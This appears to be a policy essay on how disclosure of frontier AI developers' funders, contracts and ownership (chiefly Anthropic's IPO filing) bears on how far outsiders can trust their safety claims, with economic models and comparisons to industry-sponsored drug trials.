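# Disclosure of AI developers' funding sources and the informativeness of their safety claims

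## What funding disclosure is supposed to tell outsiders about a safety claim

Companies that develop artificial intelligence publish safety claims, which are statements, reassuring or alarming, about how dangerous their models are and how well they have safeguarded them. Most people who rely on these claims cannot repeat the tests behind them. The companies depend on shareholders, lenders, donors, cloud providers and chip suppliers, many of whom gain or lose depending on what outsiders believe about the models. Funding disclosure, which is separate from publishing test results, means telling outsiders who these funders are and on what terms they supply money or computing power. It is meant to help readers make better use of a company's safety claims by showing them who funds the company.

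On 9 June 2026, the developer Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a language model it said was "made safe for general use". In April it had given an earlier model of the same class only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, because such models are very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. As Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company went from treating all existing safeguards as insufficient to a public release in less than three months. Anthropic said the safeguards had improved, and it offered evidence. Outside testers in a bug bounty had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting past the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards one in a brief first attempt.

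Five days before the launch, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon held Anthropic securities worth about $74 billion on paper. It also reported that Anthropic had promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade, and that Amazon's cloud business was reselling Claude to its own customers. In October, Anthropic published its filing for a stock-market listing, which disclosed that resale through Amazon, Google and Microsoft had brought in 48% of the company's revenue in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

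Learning about Amazon's financial ties to Anthropic does not change the evidence about Fable 5 in the June announcement, such as the number of hours the bug bounty ran, but it may change a reader's explanation of why Anthropic released the model. Amazon keeps a fee on the Claude usage it resells, so it gains from the early release of a popular model. As a shareholder it also gains from growth, though it would lose heavily if a model caused a disaster. As a seller of computing power it collects a minimum payment whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. It is also a direct rival in AI. Together these interests probably favour release and reassurance, but that is a guess about their net effect. The sums do not show that Amazon had any say in the release, since the preferred stock in its holding carries no vote. Amazon was also already a large shareholder in April, when Anthropic held the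 earlier model back, so its investment alone cannot explain why the decision changed.

Funding disclosure can reveal a conflict of interest, which is a secondary interest, usually financial, that could sway a professional judgement, whether or not it does. Anthropic told investors that relying on so few partners "could give rise to conflicts of interest", as Reuters reported in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). That warning was about the company's access to computing power, though, so readers have to work out for themselves what such conflicts might mean for its safety claims.

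### What the developer knows and outsiders do not

The developer builds the model, tests it and makes the safety claim. Its funders have a stake in how people receive that claim. Outsiders have to act on the claim without seeing inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists these outsiders as users, insurers, investors and policymakers, and the general public belongs with them. Investors can be funders, like Amazon, or outsiders, like a person deciding whether to buy shares at the listing.

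A developer knows more than outsiders about how safe its model is, but its knowledge is imperfect. Anthropic (2026) graded Fable 5's alignment risk, the risk that the model itself acts against its makers' intentions, as "very low". (The summary first gave the grade as "low", an error the company corrected on 25 June.) Anthropic raised the grade to "low" in the system card, the document in which it reports its tests, for the later Fable 5.1, because recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had left it less certain. Funding isn't needed to explain such a change. An honest developer can be wrong, and disclosing its shareholders would not reveal the error.

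Outsiders also cannot see how thoroughly the developer tested. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of an evaluation or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Policymakers, too, have limited access to information about developers' testing and monitoring, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Money could influence how thorough the testing is. According to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), developers have commercial reasons to deploy, so they design evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch rather than to search as hard as possible for failures. The reported results might then all be true and still give too favorable a picture. This argument rests on incentives, and the size of the effect remains an empirical question.

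Funding disclosure is directly relevant only to how much funders' wishes influence the developer's decisions. Readers can use it to draw conclusions about the model's risk or the quality of the tests only indirectly, by reasoning from what they believe about the developer's motives.

Economists use the term bias, written *b*, for the gap between what the developer wants outsiders to believe or do and what would be best for them given the facts. If the true risk is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the developer does best when regulators act as if it were 0.3, the bias is 0.1 towards reassurance. Bias can also point towards alarm. In its June announcement, Anthropic said that Mythos 5, the version of the same model with some safeguards lifted, had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world, a claim that both warns of danger and advertises the model. Bias may also vary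 with the audience. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October filing, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that the company was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety when it addressed investors. This is one critic's reading, but it is consistent with a bias that varies in this way.

Even a complete list of funders would allow only a rough estimate of *b*. The list shows the size of each stake, but the bias depends on how much the developer yields to the funders. Bias also comes from sources not on the list, such as the founders' own shares, rivalry with other developers, or sincere conviction.

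Proposals for openness in AI have mostly focused on things other than funding. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out in detail what developers should report about tests, incidents and safeguards. It mentions funders only as "compute sponsors", a bracketed example in a category of information meant for governments alone. Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, but to keep outside auditors independent.

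### Informativeness and trust

Disclosure helps outsiders if it makes a safety claim more informative. A claim's informativeness is how much it reduces outsiders' expected error about the truth. Error is often scored by squaring the distance between a guess and the truth, so large mistakes count for much more than small ones.

If a model's risk is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, the best guess is 0.5 and the average squared error is 1/12, or 0.083. If the developer then reliably reveals whether the risk lies in the lower or upper half, the best guess becomes 0.25 or 0.75 and the average squared error falls to 1/48, or 0.021. The claim's informativeness is this reduction, about 0.063. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) provides the general basis for this measure. When a person's loss is the square of their error, their uncertainty is the variance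 of their belief, and the information in a piece of news is the square of the distance it moves their best guess. Here the guess moves by 0.25, whose square is also about 0.063. The average squared move always equals the average reduction in variance.

That agreement assumes a reader who interprets the claim correctly. A reader who misjudges the speaker can end up worse off than with no claim, so trust, meaning a reader's readiness to take a claim at face value, may not match how informative the claim is. The table shows the average squared error for three invented developers, each facing a trusting reader and a suspicious one. The benchmark is 0.083, the error with no claim.

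| What the developer reports | What the reader does | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The true risk | Believes the figure | 0 |
| The true risk | Doubles it, stopping at 1 | 0.083 |
| Half the true risk | Believes the figure | 0.083 |
| Half the true risk | Doubles it | 0 |
| 0.1, whatever the truth | Believes the figure | 0.243 |
| 0.1, whatever the truth | Ignores it and guesses 0.5 | 0.083 |

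Readers who distrust an honest developer lose all the information in its claim. If they suspect a developer of halving the figure, their trust falls by just as much, but they can double a number that was useless to them and recover the exact figure. Readers who suspect a developer of always reporting 0.1 still learn nothing from the number, but they avoid the serious mistake of taking it at face value.

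News that a developer's large shareholder also resells its model will make many readers more suspicious of the developer's safety claims. Whether this makes their judgments more accurate depends on how reliable those claims are, which the news does not establish. A survey showing that disclosure lowers trust therefore does not show whether disclosure helps or harms. Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture on trust and audit, likewise says that trust is valuable to those who place it only if they place it well, though misplaced trust can be very valuable to people who make a business of duping others.

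The table doesn't account for the fact that developers can adapt. Once readers start doubling the reported risk, a developer who wants them to believe half the true risk will report a quarter of it. Halving by developers and doubling by readers is therefore not an equilibrium (a pattern of reporting and interpretation in which neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone). Disclosure should be judged by its effect after both sides have adjusted.

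### Cheap talk, verifiable evidence and costly signals

How much a bias can mislead outsiders depends on the kind of statement the developer makes. Cheap talk is a message that has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, binds nobody and cannot be checked. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model, in which a better-informed sender advises a receiver whose action affects them both. If the two want the same thing, the sender has no reason to mislead, and cheap talk can be very informative. As their interests diverge, the sender does better by being vague. "Safe for general use" comes close to cheap talk, because no outsider can say exactly what finding would refute it.

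Verifiable evidence is a result that the developer can withhold but not fake, such as a test log that outsiders may inspect, so the main concern is omission rather than false statements. Much of what developers publish falls between verifiable evidence and cheap talk. Anthropic wrote that one of its external partners had found Fable 5's safeguards against harmful cyber queries the most robust of any model tested. Excellent records may support that claim, but the announcement did not name the partner, and readers who cannot see the records must take the company's word that they exist. The account of the UK institute's partial success is more credible because a named public body could contradict it if it were false.

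Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, places cheap talk and verifiable evidence at two ends of a scale. In between, people can misreport but have reasons not to, such as penalties if they are caught, the effort of falsifying records, or their own dislike of lying. His example is stock analysts, who tend to inflate their recommendations when their firm also does underwriting business with the company under review. In Kartik's model, clients expect the inflation and discount it, so they are not systematically fooled. The inflation persists because clients would also discount a plain recommendation and think the stock worse than it is. An AI developer with well-known funders could end up in the same position as these analysts.

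A costly signal is an act that is harder for a dishonest or unsafe developer than for an honest or safe one. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards so cautiously that they sometimes block harmless requests, even though it expected this to frustrate users. A developer with a more dangerous model would have at least as much reason to do the same, so the caution is little evidence of how safe the model is. Holding back general release between April and June is a better candidate. A developer under heavy pressure for sales would have found the wait harder to bear, so the wait is some evidence of how strongly money influences the company's decisions. That evidence is weaker if the company lacked the computing power to serve everyone anyway, and in June it was still rationing Fable 5 on its subscription plans because it was unsure of having enough capacity.

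### From money to inference

For funding to affect what outsiders believe about safety, it first has to give the developer an incentive, through a vote, a contract, or the prospect of the next investment. That incentive then has to change the safety claim, by changing which tests the developer runs, which results it publishes, or how it words them. A funder can hold a large stake without either step happening, and evidence for one step is not evidence for the other.

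Funding disclosure has to be exact enough and early enough to use. When Fable 5 came out, Amazon did not disclose its percentage ownership of Anthropic, and outside estimates ran from the mid to the high teens. The October filing allowed a better calculation of about 9%, plus notes that could convert into roughly another 11%. By then people had been relying on the June claim for more than four months. In November, Anthropic stated on its product page for Fable 5.2 that it tests its models extensively for safety, and listed Amazon, Google and Microsoft as places to buy the model. Readers had to look in the filing to find those companies' shareholdings.

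Finally, outsiders have to use what they know about a developer's funding to judge how much to correct its safety claim, and in which direction. They have no table for looking up which kind of developer they are dealing with. The developer can anticipate the correction and will take it into account when choosing what to say, which tests to run and what to leave unsaid.

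## Who funds frontier AI developers and what the law makes them reveal

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders learned the terms of Anthropic's funding mainly from other companies' filings and reports. Amazon described its loans and options in its quarterly reports. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, notes that investment funds also published a value for their Anthropic holdings every quarter. On 26 October, Anthropic published its own *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. No other standalone frontier developer has published anything comparable, so Anthropic is the best case for studying how each kind of funding could influence a safety claim.

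Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the public sale had raised $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion. In a private sale alongside it, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares. All seven design or make chips or rent out computing power.

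### Shares, with and without votes

Anthropic's two main kinds of share carry the same claim on profits, but Class A shares have one vote each and Class N shares have none. The company describes Class N holders as "primarily strategic business partners". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic at the listing and Google 13.4%, all in Class N shares. At the offer price of $83, Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Amazon had paid in about $18 billion, and Google about $33 billion, including roughly $10 billion in the private sale. NDTV Profit reported that Amazon has neither a seat nor an observer on the board. Buyers of Class A shares also have little formal power, because the founders and a trust together control most votes.

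Shareholders gain when other people value the company more highly. This mostly favors reassurance about risk, but it can also favor claims about how powerful a model is, even alarming ones. Amazon and Google also record changes in the value of their stakes as gains or losses in their own accounts. Between January and September 2026, Amazon's private holdings added $62.9 billion to its reported gains, and Anthropic accounted for most of that, according to Lichtenberg. Google's parent, Alphabet, has reported an unrealized gain of $117 billion. A safety scare that lowered Anthropic's valuation could therefore hurt both companies' next results.

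Shareholders also have a reason to want bad news early, since a disaster would wipe out much of their shares' value. The sooner they can sell, the weaker that reason is. Amazon must keep its Anthropic shares for six months to a year after the listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. It would lose money if a false reassurance were exposed within that time, whereas an investor free to sell the next morning might profit from the same statement.

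Contracts cap Amazon's stake in Anthropic at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, though Hindustan Times noted that each company can waive its own limit. Amazon chose not to waive its limit for the listing, which seems inconsistent with its 14.6% holding. The limit is probably based on a wider count of shares. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, by Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, puts Anthropic's value at roughly $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which includes all the shares that employees, lenders and others could still claim. At $83 a share, that is about 18 billion shares, and Amazon's 1.94 billion are just under 11% of them. If Amazon converted all its loans into shares, however, it would own 23.6% of the company. Any rule that requires owners above some percentage to be named has to specify which of these measures it uses.

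Smaller investors are harder to identify. Asianet Newsable found that the prospectus did not name holders of less than 5% unless they were selling shares in the offering. Press reports put the stake of the investment firm ICONIQ Capital at about $17 billion and that of Menlo Ventures, another early backer, at more than $14 billion. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who has spent years funding work on the dangers of AI, is also an investor. His convictions may lead him to want stronger warnings, but he also has a financial interest in a higher share price. A list of investors that included him would not show which mattered more to him.

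### Loans and money still to come

An ordinary lender can get back at most what it lent, plus interest, however well the borrower does. It can lose money if the borrower fails, so it has more reason than a shareholder to want caution. But it also wants the borrower to keep earning. A lender might therefore welcome an early warning about a catastrophic risk but dislike one that merely halted sales for six months.

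Convertible notes are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, so they combine the positions of lender and shareholder. In October Amazon held $6.2 billion of them, convertible into 1.84 billion shares, or $3.37 a share. At the offer price those shares would be worth about $153 billion, so the loan's protection against loss is now trivial compared with what Amazon could gain. A reader estimating bias can therefore treat these notes as shares.

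Of the arrangements in the filing, money that a funder has promised but not yet paid most clearly gives the developer an incentive to please the funder. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion installments that depend on computing capacity milestones. Google had committed a further $20 billion that depends on performance targets, although its purchase at the listing reduced the remaining amount. If a developer had to reach a certain revenue by December to receive several billion dollars, postponing a launch to repeat a worrying test could cost it that money as well as the sales.

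A reader cannot follow the path very far, because Anthropic redacted the revenue targets. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) examined the 33 contracts and other exhibits attached to the filing and found that Anthropic had also withheld chip prices, several conversion prices and the units of capacity behind Amazon's payments. SEC rules let a company redact information that it treats as confidential and considers not material, which broadly means not important to a reasonable investor. But someone judging the safety claim for Claude Fable 5 in June would want to know whether Anthropic was close to a target when it launched the model, and whether another month of testing would have made it miss the target.

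Given the sums involved, the pressure seems to have been moderate. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could probably have survived a missed payment from Google. Its need for outside money may still grow, and it warned investors that it might have to raise more sooner than expected.

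Broadcom, which supplies chips for Anthropic, is also one of its largest potential lenders. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash as rent for equipment. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it. Broadcom has also been a shareholder since November. Anthropic has a separate $15 billion credit line from a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley, one of the two lead managers of Anthropic's share sale.

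Some lenders have a financial interest in Anthropic without lending to it. A company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, and Broadcom backs the debt. The first such arrangement, Big Sky, raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another of $63 billion on the day of the filing. These lenders depend on Anthropic's rent, so a long halt to its business would worry them, but they would not appear on a list of its shareholders or direct creditors.

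### Computing power and resale

Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. It must pay Amazon any shortfall, and can cancel that contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it. Spread evenly, the two minimums total about $2.3 billion a month. Anthropic has promised Microsoft another $44.9 billion.

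Bills of this size do not by themselves make an early launch more profitable, because the minimum is the same whether a model comes out in June or in September. But if the company might run out of money, revenue this quarter is worth more than revenue next quarter, and any test result that delays a launch costs the company more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that overestimating growth by a year could bankrupt a company that buys computing power so far ahead. The listing has made that less likely for now, although The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* puts the company's total computing commitments at nearly $900 billion.

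The suppliers want a customer that stays solvent and uses more than the minimum, which gives them a reason to prefer reassuring safety claims. Chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD also have a reason to prefer them, because they want AI to spread. Suppliers have influence because computing power is scarce. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic told investors demand for its models has consistently exceeded its computing power. Anthropic also warned that cloud companies might put their own needs first, or those of rivals in which they have invested. A supplier that decides who gets the next delivery of chips can pressure a developer without owning any voting shares. Nothing in the filing shows that a supplier has used that power to change a safety claim.

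One of the suppliers is also a rival developer. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of SpaceX. SpaceX therefore benefits if Anthropic survives, but also if customers think SpaceX's models are better.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), about 44% of Anthropic's revenue came through their cloud marketplaces in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 47% in all of 2025, 32% in 2024 and 11% in 2023. The share was 48% in the first half of 2026, so it must have fallen to around 40% in the third quarter. Reuters calculated that the three companies kept about 16 cents of every dollar of these sales in 2025. They also collect the customers' payments, and at the end of 2025 they were responsible for collecting 60% of the money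 customers owed Anthropic.

A reseller's interests in a developer's safety claims partly offset each other. It benefits from the developer's reassurance because it has to persuade cautious corporate customers that the product is safe. It also does not want to sell them a dangerous model, so it may ask for real evidence behind the claim. Because it sells competing models, it could even gain if customers came to distrust Claude and moved to its own product.

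In its final prospectus, Anthropic wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It called the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Like the earlier warning about access to computing power, the examples Lichtenberg reports concern harm to the company. For instance, the cloud companies see something of its prices and might learn things they can use in their own products. A reader of safety claims worries instead that the company and its partners might share an interest in playing down a risk to everyone else.

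### Donations

Donors expect no financial return, so their influence reflects their beliefs. They may want a developer to give stronger warnings because they fear AI, or to work faster because they hope for rapid medical progress. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, but donations are now tiny compared with what frontier developers raise from investors and lenders.

Charities have become more important shareholders. Rijo found that two irrevocable agreements among Anthropic's exhibits let Amodei vote shares owned by charities. A charity that plans to fund its work by selling shares has the same interest in their price as any other shareholder. If it also funds AI safety research, the developer's share price affects how much the charity can give to researchers who may later assess that developer.

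### What outsiders can see of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has filed confidentially for a stock market listing, so the public cannot read its prospectus, and it does not plan to list before 2027. Outsiders know about its funding from its own announcements, its partners' reports and leaks. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, it announced that Microsoft would hold about 27% of its business and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation about 26%, and that OpenAI would buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Later fundraising has probably changed the percentages. Microsoft is a listed company, so it has also had to report how OpenAI's losses affected its own accounts.

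Leaks have revealed some details that no announcement contained. During an earlier federal inquiry, Palazzolo, Holmes and Heeter, citing a person with knowledge of the situation, reported in *Anthropic’s Antitrust Advantage* that Microsoft had access to GPT-4's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and could use them to recreate much of OpenAI's software. Microsoft could build the model into its own products, so it had reasons beyond the value of its investment to want the public to think GPT-4 was safe.

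Microsoft now also owns part of Anthropic and resells Claude. An investor in two rival developers gains little from a claim that one is safer than the other, because one developer's gains may come at the other's expense. It gains more from claims that reassure regulators about frontier AI in general. A reader could miss this incentive by looking at each developer's funders separately instead of comparing the lists.

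OpenAI's delayed listing shows how the lack of a public filing makes a safety claim harder to judge. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had put off the listing to address safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. That may well be true, but the delay also came amid widespread doubts about AI companies' valuations, when waiting might have suited OpenAI financially. Knowing its investors' terms would help to separate the two explanations. If a funder had promised money on condition of an early listing, a delay would have cost OpenAI money, and the safety explanation would be easier to believe.

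Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, belongs to Alphabet and has no outside shareholders. Alphabet funds it largely from advertising and cloud revenue. In its accounts, Alphabet reports one figure for a group of shared activities that includes much of its AI research, but does not report the laboratory's finances separately. Disclosing that Google funds Google DeepMind would tell few people anything new, but Alphabet's interest in Anthropic is easier to overlook. When Google DeepMind makes reassuring claims about frontier models in general, Alphabet stands to gain through Gemini, its 13.4% stake in Anthropic and the computing power it sells to Anthropic.

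### New York's ownership rule

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is unusual among AI laws in requiring developers to disclose who owns them. It applies to "large frontier developers", broadly the biggest companies that train the most powerful models (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). Such a company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with a state office. It must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if the model's ownership changes or the reported information changes materially.

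If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately or closely held, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer, or did so at any time in the preceding five years. A beneficial owner is the person who actually enjoys or controls the holding, whoever the registered owner is. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the statement must list only current owners of 50% or more.

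The difference is large for Anthropic. If the rule had applied in September 2026, when the company was still private, Amazon and Google would have been on the list. Bloomberg calculated from the October filing, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, that Amazon held roughly 9% and Google at least 6.6%, counting all potential shares. The look-back would have added FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that bought roughly 8% of Anthropic in 2022 and collapsed later that year. Its bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024. ICONIQ and Menlo Ventures would have stayed off the list, since even $17 billion was less than 2% of a company that investors valued at $965 billion in May.

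Anthropic listed its shares six weeks before the rule takes effect, so the 50% threshold will apply to it from the first day. Amazon and Google are far below that threshold, and the look-back no longer brings in FTX. The only owner Anthropic might still have to disclose is the company through which its founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. That share has no claim on profits, and it is unclear under section 1428 whether votes alone count as an "interest". If they do, New York will learn that the founders control Anthropic; otherwise, the list of owners may be empty.

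OpenAI will probably have to reveal more, at least for a while. If it is still private in January, it will have to name every investor with a stake above 5%, including Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation unless either has fallen below that level. Once it lists its shares, the 50% threshold will apply to it too. Google DeepMind's statement would presumably name only Alphabet.

Many of the strongest ties would be missing even from a private company's list. Section 1428 does not cover loans, computing contracts or resale agreements, so Broadcom's $42 billion of notes, the bank credit line and the lenders behind the chip-leasing companies would not appear. Amazon's convertible notes would count only if the office treated the right to obtain shares as ownership. Nvidia's purchase of $10 billion of Anthropic shares at the listing comes to about 0.7% of the company, far too little to count. In September,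 New York would have learned that Amazon was a major owner of Anthropic, but not that it also rented computing to the company and sold access to Claude.

The public might learn less than the office does. Section 1428 requires the office to publish a list of the developers that have filed statements, without their contact details, but does not expressly require it to name their owners. The section's words fit a list of only the developers' names at least as well as a fuller one. One could argue that the legislature expected the office to publish the rest of each statement, because the instruction to leave out contact details would be pointless if only the names were going to be public. What the public learns will depend largely on how the office treats the statements and whether people can obtain them through public-records requests.

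The office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information, and can collect any unpaid share of the office's costs. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $184 million a day, so a day's fine is about half a second of its revenue. The ban on operating in New York without a current statement is a much stronger reason to comply, if the state is willing to enforce it.

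### What securities law adds

New York's lawmakers may have set such a high threshold for public companies because federal law already makes those companies reveal a great deal. Anthropic now has to publish audited accounts, quarterly results, its main business risks and its most important contracts. Nearly everything known about its funders' terms comes from these disclosures.

Anthropic's two largest outside owners, Amazon and Google, could, however, fall below New York's threshold and outside the SEC's main rules on large owners. Those rules require disclosure of anyone who holds more than 5% of a class of *voting* shares, and Amazon and Google own non-voting shares. Anthropic gave their holdings in its prospectus and will probably keep describing such important partners, but the 5% rules may not require it to update their percentages every year. Amazon and Google may also not have to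 file the ownership notices that SEC rules require of large holders of voting stock.

Finding a developer's financial ties also requires reading more than one company's filings. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with everything its suppliers, investors and hosts had filed with the SEC that year, and counted 18 ties, treating Google's shares and its cloud contract as two. Both sides named the tie in only four cases: Amazon, Broadcom, SpaceX and the data-center company Nscale. Only Anthropic named the tie in eight cases, only the partner did in four, and neither did in the remaining two. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, which reported the contract in its own filings, but Anthropic's prospectus never mentions Akamai. Even when both sides report a tie, they may value it differently. Amazon's and Anthropic's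 valuations of the same convertible notes differed by $15.7 billion.

These omissions don't necessarily break any rule. Each company reports what matters to its own investors, and a contract that is large for Akamai may be small for Anthropic. To find out who gains from an Anthropic safety claim, a reader has to combine information from a dozen sets of accounts, which is possible only for partners that are listed companies.

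### AI laws and the Federal Trade Commission

AI-specific laws mostly require developers to disclose information about their models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models before releasing them, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. It also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Californians may therefore get fuller safety claims than before, but SB 53 does not require developers to name their shareholders, lenders or cloud partners.

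The European Union's AI Act also does not require providers of general-purpose models to disclose who owns them, or who supplied their computing power and on what terms. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, covering matters such as how they trained and tested the model and how much computing power they used, and publish a summary of the training data. Separate EU rules against money laundering require companies incorporated in a member state to register their main owners, generally those with more than 25%. At that threshold, Anthropic would not have to register Amazon or Google even if it were a European company.

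The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, came closest to examining the whole relationship. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. The staff found that the cloud companies obtained shares and rights to part of the developers' revenue, and that the developers agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' clouds. The cloud companies also had, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted and some rights of control. A right to be consulted could matter a good deal for a safety claim, but it would not appear on a list of shareholders.

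The inquiry shows that an authority with legal powers can uncover such terms even when a developer is private. But it was a single study of three partnerships that focused on competition, and the staff described much of what they found in general terms. It also came before most of the commitments in Anthropic's filing, including the Broadcom notes. Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry as the FTC's chair, said in November 2026 that the cloud companies' stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, as Lichtenberg reported. No US agency has a standing duty to conduct a similar inquiry into safety claims.

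The table lists the main ties and what each regime reveals about them. In the New York columns, "reveals" means that the developer must give the information to the state office, which may or may not publish it.

| Tie | SEC filings of a listed developer | New York: private developer | New York: listed developer | SB 53 and EU AI Act | FTC report (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting shares | Reveals holders above 5% | Reveals owners of 5% or more, including the past five years | Reveals owners of 50% or more | No | In outline |
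| Non-voting shares | Anthropic gave Amazon's and Google's stakes; the main 5% rules may not require it | Reveals 5% or more, if the office counts them | Reveals 50% or more, if the office counts them | No | In outline |
| Stakes below 5% | Rarely, unless the holder sells in the offering | No, unless above 5% in the past five years | No | No | No |
| Convertible notes | Large ones, with some terms blacked out | Only if they count as ownership | Only if they count as ownership and reach 50% | No | In outline |
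| Promised investment | Large sums, but not the revenue targets | No | No | No | In outline |
| Other loans | Large ones | No | No | No | No |
| Minimum-spend cloud contracts | Most large ones | No | No | No | In outline |
| Chip supply and leases | Large ones, without prices | No | No | No | In outline |
| Resale of the model | Share of revenue and total fees | No | No | No | In outline |
| Donations | Only where they involve shares or insiders | No | No | No | No |

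## Whether funding predicts slanted findings, including among outside evaluators

Knowing that Amazon owns part of Anthropic, or Microsoft part of OpenAI, helps a reader judge a safety claim only if such funding tends to slant claims in a predictable direction. The best evidence of whether it does comes from medicine. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* points out that most reports of clinical trials name their sponsors, and that trials within a field are often similar enough for researchers to compare the sponsored ones with the rest.

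### Sponsored trials in medicine

In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by drug and device makers with studies that had other funding. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Lundh and colleagues reported the differences as risk ratios. A ratio of 1 means that a feature was equally common in sponsored and other studies, and 1.27 means that it was 27% more common in sponsored studies.

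| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

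If 50 of every 100 independent trials found that a drug worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials did. The difference is substantial, but most of those 64 trials would have found that the drug worked even without sponsorship.

The results on harms are the closest in the table to an AI safety claim, but they have the weakest evidence. They come from only four papers, and sponsored studies could be anywhere from less likely than others to almost three times as likely to report reassuring results. Lundh and colleagues rated this evidence as very low in quality, compared with moderate for the evidence on whether products work. The well-known finding about drug-company funding is therefore mainly about effectiveness, and is much less informative about safety.

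Reviewers usually look for bias with a standard checklist, but differences on it did not explain the gap. Sponsored and other trials did about equally well at assigning patients at random, concealing the assignments, following patients up and reporting all the outcomes. Sponsored trials did better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment).

Decisions that sponsors make before a trial starts are probably part of the explanation. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) reports that the Cochrane team listed framing the question and designing the study among the ways a sponsor can influence the outcome. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different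 dose of the same drug. Such a trial can pass every item on the checklist without showing whether a competitor's drug is better. An AI developer could likewise run a flawless test for a danger it already expects not to find in its model.

Conclusions in sponsored studies also matched the studies' own results less often. Readers can correct for that by reading the results instead of the summary, if the results are published.

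Sponsored trials may report favorable results more often partly because they test better drugs, since a company that has seen promising early data on a drug will pay for more trials of it. Comparing published trials cannot fully separate this effect from slant.

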